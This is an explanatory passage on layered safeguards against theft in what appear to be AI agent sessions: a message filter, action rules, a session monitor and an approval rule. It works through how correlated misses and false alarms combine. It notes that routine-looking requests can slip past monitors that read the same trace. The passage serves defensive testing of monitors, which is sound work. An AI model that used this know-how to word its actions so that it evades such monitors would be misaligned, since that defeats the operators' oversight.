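Several imperfect safeguards can look very strong on paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message filter misses 80% of thefts, a set of action rules misses 50% and a session monitor misses 20%. Suppose also that any one of them can stop a theft in time. If their misses are independent, the share of thefts that gets past all three is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.08$$

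Out of 100 attempted thefts, the filter stops 20, the rules stop 40 of the remaining 80, and the monitor stops 32 of the last 40, so eight succeed.

But the safeguards may miss the same thefts. Suppose the 20 thefts that get past the monitor are the most carefully disguised, and that the rules and the filter miss them too. Then 20 out of 100 succeed, and the other safeguards haven't stopped any theft that the monitor would have missed. The joint miss rate can't be higher than 20%, because the monitor stops the other 80% whatever the others do. It could also be zero, if the rules or the filter happened to catch every theft that the monitor missed. The individual miss rates therefore show only that

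$$0 \leq P(\text{all three miss}) \leq 0.2$$

Even a small group of careful thieves can move the result most of the way to the upper limit. Suppose 15 of the 100 thefts get past every safeguard because they look completely routine. To keep the same overall miss rates, the filter must miss 65 of the other 85, the rules 35 and the monitor 5. If those misses are independent, the expected number of successful thefts is

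$$15 + 85 \times \frac{65}{85} \times \frac{35}{85} \times \frac{5}{85} \approx 16.6$$

That is about twice the 8% from the simple multiplication, although each safeguard is exactly as accurate as before.

Safeguards that rely on the same evidence are more likely to miss the same cases. A message filter and a session monitor both read the words in the trace, so a thief who writes only routine requests may get past both. For the same reason, replacing the filter with a second session monitor might help less than its recall suggests. The approval rule depends on what the supplier says when someone calls, which careful wording in the session doesn't change. Its misses have different causes, such as a dishonest approver or a type of payment that the rule doesn't cover.

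An operator can measure how often the safeguards all miss the same attack by running them on the same harmful test sessions and counting the sessions that get past every one. Testing each safeguard separately can't provide this number. The test should include attackers who know about the safeguards, because they will look for routes that every safeguard misses.

False alarms also combine. If the filter, the rules and the monitor wrongly stop 1%, 2% and 0.5% of harmless sessions, and any one of them can stop a session, together they will stop between 2% and 3.5%. Independent errors would give about 3.47%, close to the maximum. Overlap lowers the combined rate because two safeguards that stop the same harmless session cause only one interruption.
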